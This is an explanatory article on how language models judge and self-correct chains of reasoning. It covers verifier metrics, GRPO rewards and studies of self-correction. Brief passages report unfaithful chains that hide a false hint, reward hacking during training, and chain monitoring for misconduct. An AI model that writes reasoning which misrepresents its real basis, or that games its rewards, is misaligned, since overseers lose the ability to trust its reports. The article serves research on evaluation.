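# How language models critique and judge chains of reasoning

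## Chains of thought, critics and judges

A chain of thought, or chain, is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Users can ask for one with an instruction such as "think step by step", and developers now train models to write long chains without being asked. Because a chain is text, another model can read it, and developers use models this way to find mistakes, set training rewards and look for signs of misconduct. A model in this role is called a judge. It reads another model's output, often with the chain, and returns a verdict or a score.

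### A chain with one wrong step

Consider a request for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use this problem to show what a chain looks like, and later add a slip to it. With the slip, the chain runs roughly as follows:

1. The perimeter is the sum of the three sides. Two of them are 5 cm and 12 cm.
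2. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square of the hypotenuse is 5² + 12² = 25 + 144 = 169.
3. The hypotenuse is therefore √169 = 16 cm.
4. Adding the hypotenuse of 13 cm to the other two sides gives 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

The answer, 30 cm, is correct, but step 3 gets the square root of 169 wrong. The root is 13, which step 4 uses with no mention that the figure has changed.

A grader who only compares the final answer, 30, with the answer key passes the chain, while one who checks the steps finds the error in step 3. If step 4 had used the 16, the total would have been 33 cm, and the answer key would have shown that the answer was wrong but not where the error was. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a correct answer is necessary for a correct solution but not sufficient. Invalid chains with correct answers are common on hard problems. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning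 Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a rate of 51.8% for them on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. A proof has no short answer to look up, so a grader has only the steps to check.

Lee and Hockenmaier group the ways a step can go wrong into four categories. A step is ungrounded if it misstates the question, for example by giving a leg as 15 cm. It is invalid if it contains an error, like step 3. It is incoherent if it uses something that no earlier step established, such as a sudden "now add 42". It lacks utility if it brings the answer no closer, even if it is true. A judge tuned to catch one of these faults will not necessarily catch the others.

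A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's attempts receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Fixed rules then scored the format and the final answer, but not the content of the reasoning. During training, the chains grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the model began to break off with "wait" and reconsider. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American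 mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The triangle chain would earn the full reward under such rules despite its slip.

Judging a chain of thought assumes that the model writes one and does much of its reasoning in it. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), the leading models still write their reasoning as text, but they need it less than they did. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, can complete a much wider range of tasks without a chain. Developers also have reasons to keep raw chains private, such as preventing competitors from training on them.

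### Steps that contradict and steps that undo

An inconsistent step contradicts earlier steps, does not follow from them, or conflicts with the final answer. Step 4 of the triangle chain is inconsistent because it gives the hypotenuse as 13 cm, while step 3 gave it as 16. A judge can spot this without an answer key. Deciding which step is wrong is harder, because step 4 contradicts the step before it but has the correct number. Graders also differ over whether to mark a step wrong when it builds on an earlier error. For *Hard2Verify*, a collection of mathematical solutions with human grades for every step, Pandit and colleagues counted a step as incorrect if it contained a mistake or followed from an earlier mistake. An "error carried forward" rule would instead give credit for correct reasoning from a wrong figure.

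A self-defeating step overturns a correct conclusion the model had already reached in the same chain. Suppose step 3 had correctly given the hypotenuse as 13 cm and step 4 had correctly given the perimeter as 30 cm, and the chain had then continued, "Wait, the hypotenuse spans both legs, so it is 5 + 12 = 17 cm, and the perimeter is 34 cm." The correction of a real mistake looks the same on the surface, so a judge can't rely on the phrasing and has to work out which result is correct.

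### Faithful chains

A chain can be free of errors and still give a false picture of how the model got its answer. A faithful chain is one that reflects the considerations that produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes an older definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, under which a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". (Many authors also call a step faithful when it merely agrees with the question and the earlier steps, as Lee and Hockenmaier note. That is a different property.)

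Barez and colleagues require that the conclusion depend on the steps and that the chain leave out no critical cause, though it need not record every internal operation. In their example, the prompt for the triangle problem includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model may copy the 32 into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint, so the chain omits what decided the answer.

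They list sound reasoning as a further condition, though they acknowledge that a model can itself reason badly. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) treat soundness separately from faithfulness and call it validity, which is a more useful division for judging. If a model actually used 16 as the value of √169 and answered 33 cm, its chain would be faithful but invalid. A chain would be valid but unfaithful if the model had memorised the answer and then written a flawless derivation around it.

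Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes. A judge that only reads the text cannot do this, but the text sometimes gives it reason to suspect that a chain is unfaithful. For example, following the triangle chain literally would not give 30 cm, so some of the work must have been left out of the written steps.

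### Critics and judges

In self-critique, a model checks its own chain or answer for errors. If it then revises its answer, the whole procedure is self-correction. Researchers call self-correction intrinsic when the model receives no outside information, such as a test result or search results. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies circularity as the main difficulty. A critic with the same blind spots as the model that wrote the chain misses the same errors, and rereading cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Running the code or redoing the sum with a calculator avoids this problem where such a tool exists.

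A second model can check the reasoning instead, though it may be closely related to the first. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) distinguishes self-verification, verification by another model of the same family (Llama 3 in a different size, for instance) and verification by a model from a different family. Some models also check their own reasoning without being asked. Lu and colleagues searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 family, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A reasoning model that is told to check its work has therefore often checked it once already.

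Judges take three main forms. The simplest is a general-purpose model prompted with the question, the chain and the criteria. Its task may be to judge whether the whole chain is correct, find the first error, or check one particular step. This kind of judge needs no training, and changing the prompt is enough to create a new one, but it often does worse than fine-tuned judges on reasoning benchmarks, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025).

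A trained scorer returns a number rather than a written critique, for instance the probability that a solution is correct. Engineers build one by attaching a small output layer to a language model and training it on labelled examples. A process reward model returns such a number for each step of the chain. Scores are convenient for ranking, but a score of 0.1 for step 3 doesn't show what is wrong with the step, such as a mistaken square root.

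The remaining form is a verifier (a judge that decides whether a solution or proof is correct) that writes an analysis before its verdict. For the triangle, it might write that 13² is 169 and 16² is 256, so step 3 is false, before rejecting the solution. Some designs add a small scoring layer that reads the finished analysis and turns it into a number. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shortcut that produces a score before any analysis is written, using the probability that the model will open its critique with the word "Correct". *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) recounts how developers first trained written verifiers to imitate example judgments, then trained them on pairs of better and worse judgments, and more recently used reinforcement learning. Some written verifiers now grade entire proofs.

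The boundaries are loose. Lu and colleagues prompted ordinary models to reason before deciding, so the models acted as written verifiers, though they weren't trained for it.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning a judge's score can take the place of the answer key. A common recipe is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Guo and colleagues used for DeepSeek-R1. For each question the model writes a group of attempts, 16 in their case. Each attempt receives a reward r, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

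A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes chains with a positive advantage more likely and chains with a negative one less likely. Suppose a judge scores four chains 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses a judge's score between 0 and 1 directly in this formula. The score comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks yes or no. Rubrics let developers train on tasks that have no single checkable answer.

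Because only differences within the group count, a judge that gives every chain the same score, high or low, adds nothing to the ranking, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves. The standard set-up also gives every token of a chain the same advantage, which is the problem *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts from. If the triangle chain scores above its group because of its answer, training reinforces the wrong step "√169 = 16" along with the rest.

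The choice of judge affects the trained model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the model's scores. Another problem is reward hacking, in which the model under training finds outputs that score well without doing the task. For this reason, Guo and colleagues did not use trained reward models for reasoning tasks. They used them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

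### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is misleading when most chains are valid or most are invalid. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out that if a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rater who accepts everything scores 90%. Using two separate rates avoids this problem. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid solutions that a judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid solutions that it rejects. The rater who accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%.

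Pandit and colleagues combine the rates in two ways. Balanced accuracy is their ordinary average. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so it is low when either is low. A judge that accepts everything scores 50% on balanced accuracy but 0 on balanced F1. When Pandit and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 check individual steps, it scored 56% on balanced accuracy and 25% on balanced F1. Together, these scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only about 14% of the incorrect ones.

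What these rates mean in practice depends on the share of chains that are valid. For example, a judge might accept 90% of the valid chains and 50% of the invalid ones in a set of 100, of which 40 are valid.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid chains | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Invalid chains | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The judge accepts 66 chains, of which only 36 (55%) are valid. Its balanced F1 is 64%. Its plain accuracy is 66%, not much above the 60% that a judge would get by rejecting everything. Lu and colleagues call the difference between the 55% and the original 40% the verifier gain. It approximates how much more often a user would get a valid chain by asking for new attempts until the judge accepts one.

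The judge would improve most by accepting fewer invalid chains. Raising its TPR to 100% without changing its TNR would make it accept 70 chains, of which 40 (57%) are valid. Raising its TNR to 90% instead would make it accept 42, of which 36 (86%) are valid. Starting with more valid chains also helps. If 80 of the 100 were valid, the original judge would accept 72 valid chains and 10 invalid ones, so 88% of the chains it accepted would be valid.

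Which error matters more depends on how the verdict is used. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) deals with scientific discovery, where the judge filters candidate solutions for human experts. It therefore caps the share of valid solutions that the judge may reject, and maximises the TNR within that cap. When the verdict serves directly as a training reward, no expert checks the accepted chains, and the 30 invalid ones receive the same reward as the 36 valid ones.

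## Asking a model to check its own answer

The easiest way to check a model's answer is to ask the same model to review it, which takes only another prompt. In 2022 and 2023 researchers built several systems on this idea and reported large gains. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether a model could improve its reasoning this way without outside help. After two rounds of self-correction, every model tested scored lower on every benchmark than it had with its first answers.

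### The early critique loops

Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, uses self-critique to make a model's answers less harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that they had trained only to be helpful and took it through these steps:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
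2. A fixed instruction asks the model to point out what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. It writes that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the "constitution".

Bai and colleagues collected four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts and trained a model on them. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, but even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, leaving out the critique made little difference to the revisions. A revision can make a reply less harmful even if the critique behind it is wrong, but in arithmetic a wrong critique can lead the model to replace a correct answer with an incorrect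 one.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) improves a model's answers directly, with no training. The same model writes an answer, gives feedback that names a specific fault and a way to fix it, and writes a new answer based on that feedback, using a separate prompt for each step. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat up to four times, with all earlier attempts kept in the prompt. Gains from this loop were large on writing tasks. In comparisons of dialogue replies, GPT-4's preference score was 74.6% with the loop and 25.4% without it. On school maths problems, the loop made almost no difference. GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. In 94% of the maths cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The maths gain exceeded five points when the model received outside information on whether its current answer was wrong.

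*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The actor reads its latest reflections, usually one to three, before it tries again. An agent using this loop completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. Shinn and colleagues also reported a 20% improvement on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On HotpotQA, however, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so a reflection could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. The reflections still added eight points over simply showing the agent its previous attempt.

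### Accuracy before and after

Huang and colleagues chose benchmarks on which loops with access to correct labels had done well. Besides HotpotQA, they used GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each round of self-correction took two further calls to the model, one to review the previous answer and one to answer again using that review. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets. To save money, they tested the other models on 200 random questions from each set except HotpotQA, which had only 100 questions.

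In a separate condition, Huang and colleagues compared each answer with the correct label and stopped the loop once the answer was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
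| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama 2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

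The labels account for much of the improvement that seemed to come from self-critique in the earlier results. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. Suppose a program replaced every answer marked wrong with a random option it had not yet tried. It would fix a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second, or half in total. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

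Without labels, the model has to decide for itself whether to keep an answer, and GPT-3.5 often decided badly. On GSM8K, it kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and its changes made right answers wrong more often than they corrected wrong ones. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends, a quarter of whom won't come, and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest at $2 each. GPT-3.5 first deducted the absent quarter twice and answered $18, then corrected the answer to $24. In another, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts are four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, then reported a mistake in its calculation and changed the answer.

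Some of the damage came from the wording of the request. GPT-3.5's prompt told it to "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often plausible, so a model in search of problems can easily move to one of them. Huang and colleagues tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. The best for GPT-4-Turbo asked it to verify whether the answer was correct and explain why. After two rounds its accuracy was 91.0% on GSM8K and 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, in each case one question out of 200 below where it began. For that model, "no gain" is a fairer description than "harm". Llama 2 lost many answers with every prompt. (Presenting the same answer as someone else's work can also change a model's verdict.)

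### The cost of the extra calls

A method that calls the model several times should beat other methods that use the same number of calls. The usual comparison is self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question and takes the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared it with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies reached 83.2% after one round of debate, which took six responses in total, while a vote over six independent responses reached 85.3%. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%.

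They did not run this comparison for a model criticising itself alone. But a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% after one round of self-correction, which uses three calls, while a vote over three responses scored 82.5%. Because the versions differ, the seven-point gap is only a rough guide.

Self-correction can also seem to improve answers when the first prompt states the task less clearly than the feedback prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them. The feedback prompt then asked the model to look for missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first answer, and self-correction then reduced coverage to 75.1%.

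### Finding an error and fixing one

Self-correction can fail because the model doesn't find the error or can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested these two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 chains that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. In one chain, the model was sorting four words and dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none only 52.9% of the time.

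To test whether a model can fix a mistake once it knows where the mistake is, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake in its own chain. They kept the steps before the mistake, sampled up to eight replacements for the faulty step until one differed from the original, and let the model continue from there. Across the five tasks, this corrected 18–44% of the wrong answers and made at most 11% of the right ones wrong. Cutting the chain at a random step instead corrected only 5–22% of the wrong answers and made 7–16% of the right ones wrong. Knowing the location helped, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. A later paper, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), reports that models struggle to locate the first error in a student's solution even when given a reference solution.

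More checking can produce more false alarms. When Tyen and colleagues asked a model about each step separately and let it reason at length about each one, it reported more mistakes in chains that had none. They suggest that each additional call to the model is another chance for a false alarm. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps, and these errors were independent, it would flag at least one step in about 40% of sound ten-step chains.

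Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studied problems whose answers a short program can check. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to colour the points of 100 small graphs so that no two connected points shared a colour. It solved 16. They then let it criticise and revise its own colourings for up to 15 rounds, and it solved one. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in this process for 40 of the graphs, but never recognised one. In 39 of those cases it claimed conflicts between points that were not connected and went on revising.

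With a program as the checker, the score rose to about 40%. The score was similar whether the program listed every conflict or only prompted GPT-4 to try again. Sampling 15 independent colourings from GPT-4 and using the program to pick out a correct one also gave 40%. On this task, the gain came from making more attempts and reliably recognising a correct answer, and the criticism added little.

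GPT-4 had accepted fewer than one in ten colourings, but on planning problems it made the opposite error and accepted most invalid plans. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested it on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in a required order. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 puzzles alone, 55 with its own criticism and 88 with an external plan checker. As a verifier, it accepted 54 of 55 valid plans (a true positive rate of 98%) but rejected only 7 of 45 invalid ones (a true negative rate of 16%). For a conventional program, checking a solution to these problems is easier than finding one, as computer scientists often expect, but GPT-4 did not show that advantage.

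### When a second look helps

Whether self-correction pays depends on three numbers. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers. Let f be the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that the second look makes right, and b the damage rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The right answers that survive are a(1 − b) of the total, and the repaired ones are (1 − a)f. The new accuracy is therefore

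a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a leaves a change of (1 − a)f − ab. The change is positive when

f / b > a / (1 − a)

When a model starts at 50% accuracy, checking its own answers raises accuracy if the repair rate exceeds the damage rate. At 80%, the repair rate must be more than four times the damage rate, and at 95% more than nineteen times, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by those ratios.

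GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 GSM8K test questions correctly. Fixing every mistake would have added nine right answers, but after two rounds of self-correction it had 13 fewer than it started with. Using the correct labels to decide when to stop prevents this loss because the model never changes a right answer, so every wrong answer it fixes raises the score.

Correcting a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy even when the errors are located perfectly. Tyen and colleagues gave a model the true error locations on a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them. Correction fixed 43.9% of the wrong answers (f) but made 6.7% of the right answers wrong (b). They calculated that at these rates a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. The gains and losses cancel at about 87% accuracy. Right answers can be lost because some chains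 reach them despite a faulty step, and rewriting that step can lead to a different answer.

The true positive and true negative rates limit b and f if the model revises only the answers it rejects. In a single round, it can't repair a larger share of the wrong answers than it rejects, so f is at most the true negative rate. Likewise, b is at most one minus the true positive rate. A checker like GPT-4 on Blocksworld would break few valid plans but leave most invalid plans unchanged.

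### Which errors a model can repair

When a more accurate model revises its answers, it has more correct ones that it could change to wrong ones, and its remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) calls this second possibility the error depth hypothesis. Li gave 500 of the harder GSM8K problems to three models and asked each to correct its wrong answers. DeepSeek-Chat (94% accurate) corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 (66% accurate) corrected 26.8% and Claude 3 Haiku (70% accurate) corrected 29.1%. According to the models' own labels, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, while 77% of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or faulty logic.

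The idea is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate is 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other models' rates. All three models are old, and the labels came from the same models whose judgement was being tested. Li also did not measure how often the models changed correct answers to wrong ones. Changing just five of DeepSeek's 470 correct answers to wrong ones would have cancelled the gain.

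Li's other results complicate the split between finding and fixing. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, yet it corrected 29% when told to check and fix them, probably because it solved some of the problems afresh. Hints about the location of the error reduced GPT-3.5's corrections from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. These hints came from the models themselves and may have pointed to the wrong step, so they don't contradict Tyen and colleagues, who supplied true locations. (Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight.)

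A model that correctly diagnoses its mistake may still repeat it. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers, without copying existing items. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Only 59 of the models' 256 first attempts passed. Each model then explained why its failed items had failed, wrote itself advice and tried again, which raised the average pass rate from 23% to 44%.

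Weatherhead and colleagues attribute much of this gain to extra attempts. Of 120 first failures sorted by type, 97 (81%) led to another failure of the same type. Among failed retries, 89% repeated the original type of fault when the model received no advice, and 84–85% did when it received its own advice. Models marketed for their reasoning showed no advantage. However, language models did the grading and agreed only moderately with human graders. The models being tested also revised only items that the graders had already failed. As in Reflexion, this fixed the damage rate at zero, so the doubled pass rate does not measure what a model would achieve without being told which items to revise.

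### Gains in a broader benchmark

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers more methods and reports more favourable results. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, compares 11 correction methods on questions from seven datasets, with models up to early 2025. Averaged over methods and models, accuracy rose by 12.7 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by 5.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It fell by 1.4 on GSM8K. Results varied widely by method. On GSM8K, Self-Refine raised accuracy by 5.3 points, while Reflexion without external tools lowered it by 18.8.

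The largest gain, on GPQA, deserves some suspicion because the baseline was 18.6%, while random guessing would give 25% in that dataset's usual four-option format. When the first prompt leaves models below chance, any second prompt has a lot of room to improve the score. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in the concept-coverage task. The sample was also small, at about 100 questions per dataset.

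Tie and colleagues found smaller gains for models that already correct themselves while reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which learned to check its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, stayed close to its baseline on most tasks, but the small reasoning model QwQ improved on most datasets. External methods, which can use search engines or knowledge bases, generally gave steadier results. However, Tayal and colleagues note that a model can receive an accurate error report from a tool and still misjudge its cause.

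### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train a model to revise well. Much of this work builds on SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Training on examples of corrected answers had worked poorly, in part because models learned to give their best answer first and leave it unchanged. SCoRe's first stage rewards a correct second attempt and penalizes first attempts that differ much from what the model would have written before this training. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus if the answer improves and a deduction if it gets worse.

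This training mainly taught Gemini 1.5 Flash to leave right answers alone. Before training, reviewing its answers on MATH lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, reviewing them raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Wrong-to-right changes rose only from 4.6% to 5.8% of all problems, while right-to-wrong changes fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The model therefore changed 30% of its initially right answers to wrong ones before training, and 2% after it.

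Later reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, correct themselves within the chain of reasoning. This can fix errors, but a model can still abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* treats checking as a skill to train in its own right and reports that this training improves problem-solving.

### Newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could correct their own answers without outside feedback. Averaged across the models, self-correction improved results on every benchmark. The paper reports how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so readers can calculate the repair and damage rates.

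In the table, SAT is the task of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions. The last two columns give the f/b ratio the model needed to break even and the ratio it achieved.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repair rate f | Damage rate b | f/b needed | f/b achieved |
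|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 73% | 0% | 3.1 | no damage |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% | 4.2 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% | 0.52 | 0.59 |

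On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed right answers to wrong ones at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones, but its score still rose slightly because two thirds of its first answers were wrong. Neither that gain nor Gemini 3 Pro's gain on multiple-choice BBEH was statistically significant. The strongest model had little room to improve on BBEH, but it rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The SAT results differ most from those of 2023. Like graph colouring, SAT has solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, yet in 2023 GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 100 correct colourings. In Stav and colleagues' test, each model changed a right SAT answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems, and self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on average. The general claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper therefore no longer holds, at least for problems whose answers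 a model can check against explicit conditions. Across the BBEH tasks, self-correction produced larger gains where two judge models had rated the answers as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). On tasks that scored low for both verifiability and reasoning, such as recommending films, it tended to have no effect or make the answers worse.

Newer models can also revise their answers needlessly. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. Its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, while the other four models improved.

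Huang and colleagues' comparison with voting, Tyen and colleagues' test with known error locations and the Blocksworld experiment all used models from 2023. Stav and colleagues' results show that checking an answer can beat answering once, but they did not include a majority vote, so it is unclear whether checking is the best use of the extra calls.

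## The same error attributed to the model or to someone else

A model that leaves an error in its own answer may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and fail to use it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by showing a model the same error once as its own work and once as someone else's. If the model corrects the error only when it seems to come from someone else, it had the knowledge but failed to use it on its own work.

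The method relies on the chat template, which joins all the messages in a conversation into one text and marks each with a role. System messages contain the developer's instructions, user messages contain what the person types, assistant messages contain the model's own output, and tool messages contain results from programs such as a calculator. A researcher can therefore attribute any text to the model by placing it in an assistant message.

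### Self-Correction Bench

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses matched pairs that put the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3," and the model responds that the answer is 2. In the other version, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3." It ends its turn without correcting the error.

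The errors come at three levels of difficulty. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with obviously wrong answers. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 wrote a mistake into the solutions of 1,313 school maths problems and carried it through to a wrong result. PRM800K-SC has 448 maths solutions in which a language model had made a real mistake. Tsui counted how often a model still reached the correct answer and computed

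blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On GSM8K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors in user messages but only 1.9% of those in its own replies. Its blind spot, the relative drop in recovery rate when the error is in its own reply, is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

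Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which cut the average blind spot by 89.3% with no training. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Problem set | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

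Some of this gap may have little to do with authorship. A user's message calls for a response, so the model has to write something about the 3. A reply that already contains an answer looks finished, so the model can stop there, but "Wait" makes stopping unnatural. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate a message's role from its position in the conversation.

The planted errors also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may not have known how to fix the rest, so the figure is a lower limit on what they could have caught. The 64.5% figure does not predict how many unplanted mistakes a model would catch if they appeared as someone else's.

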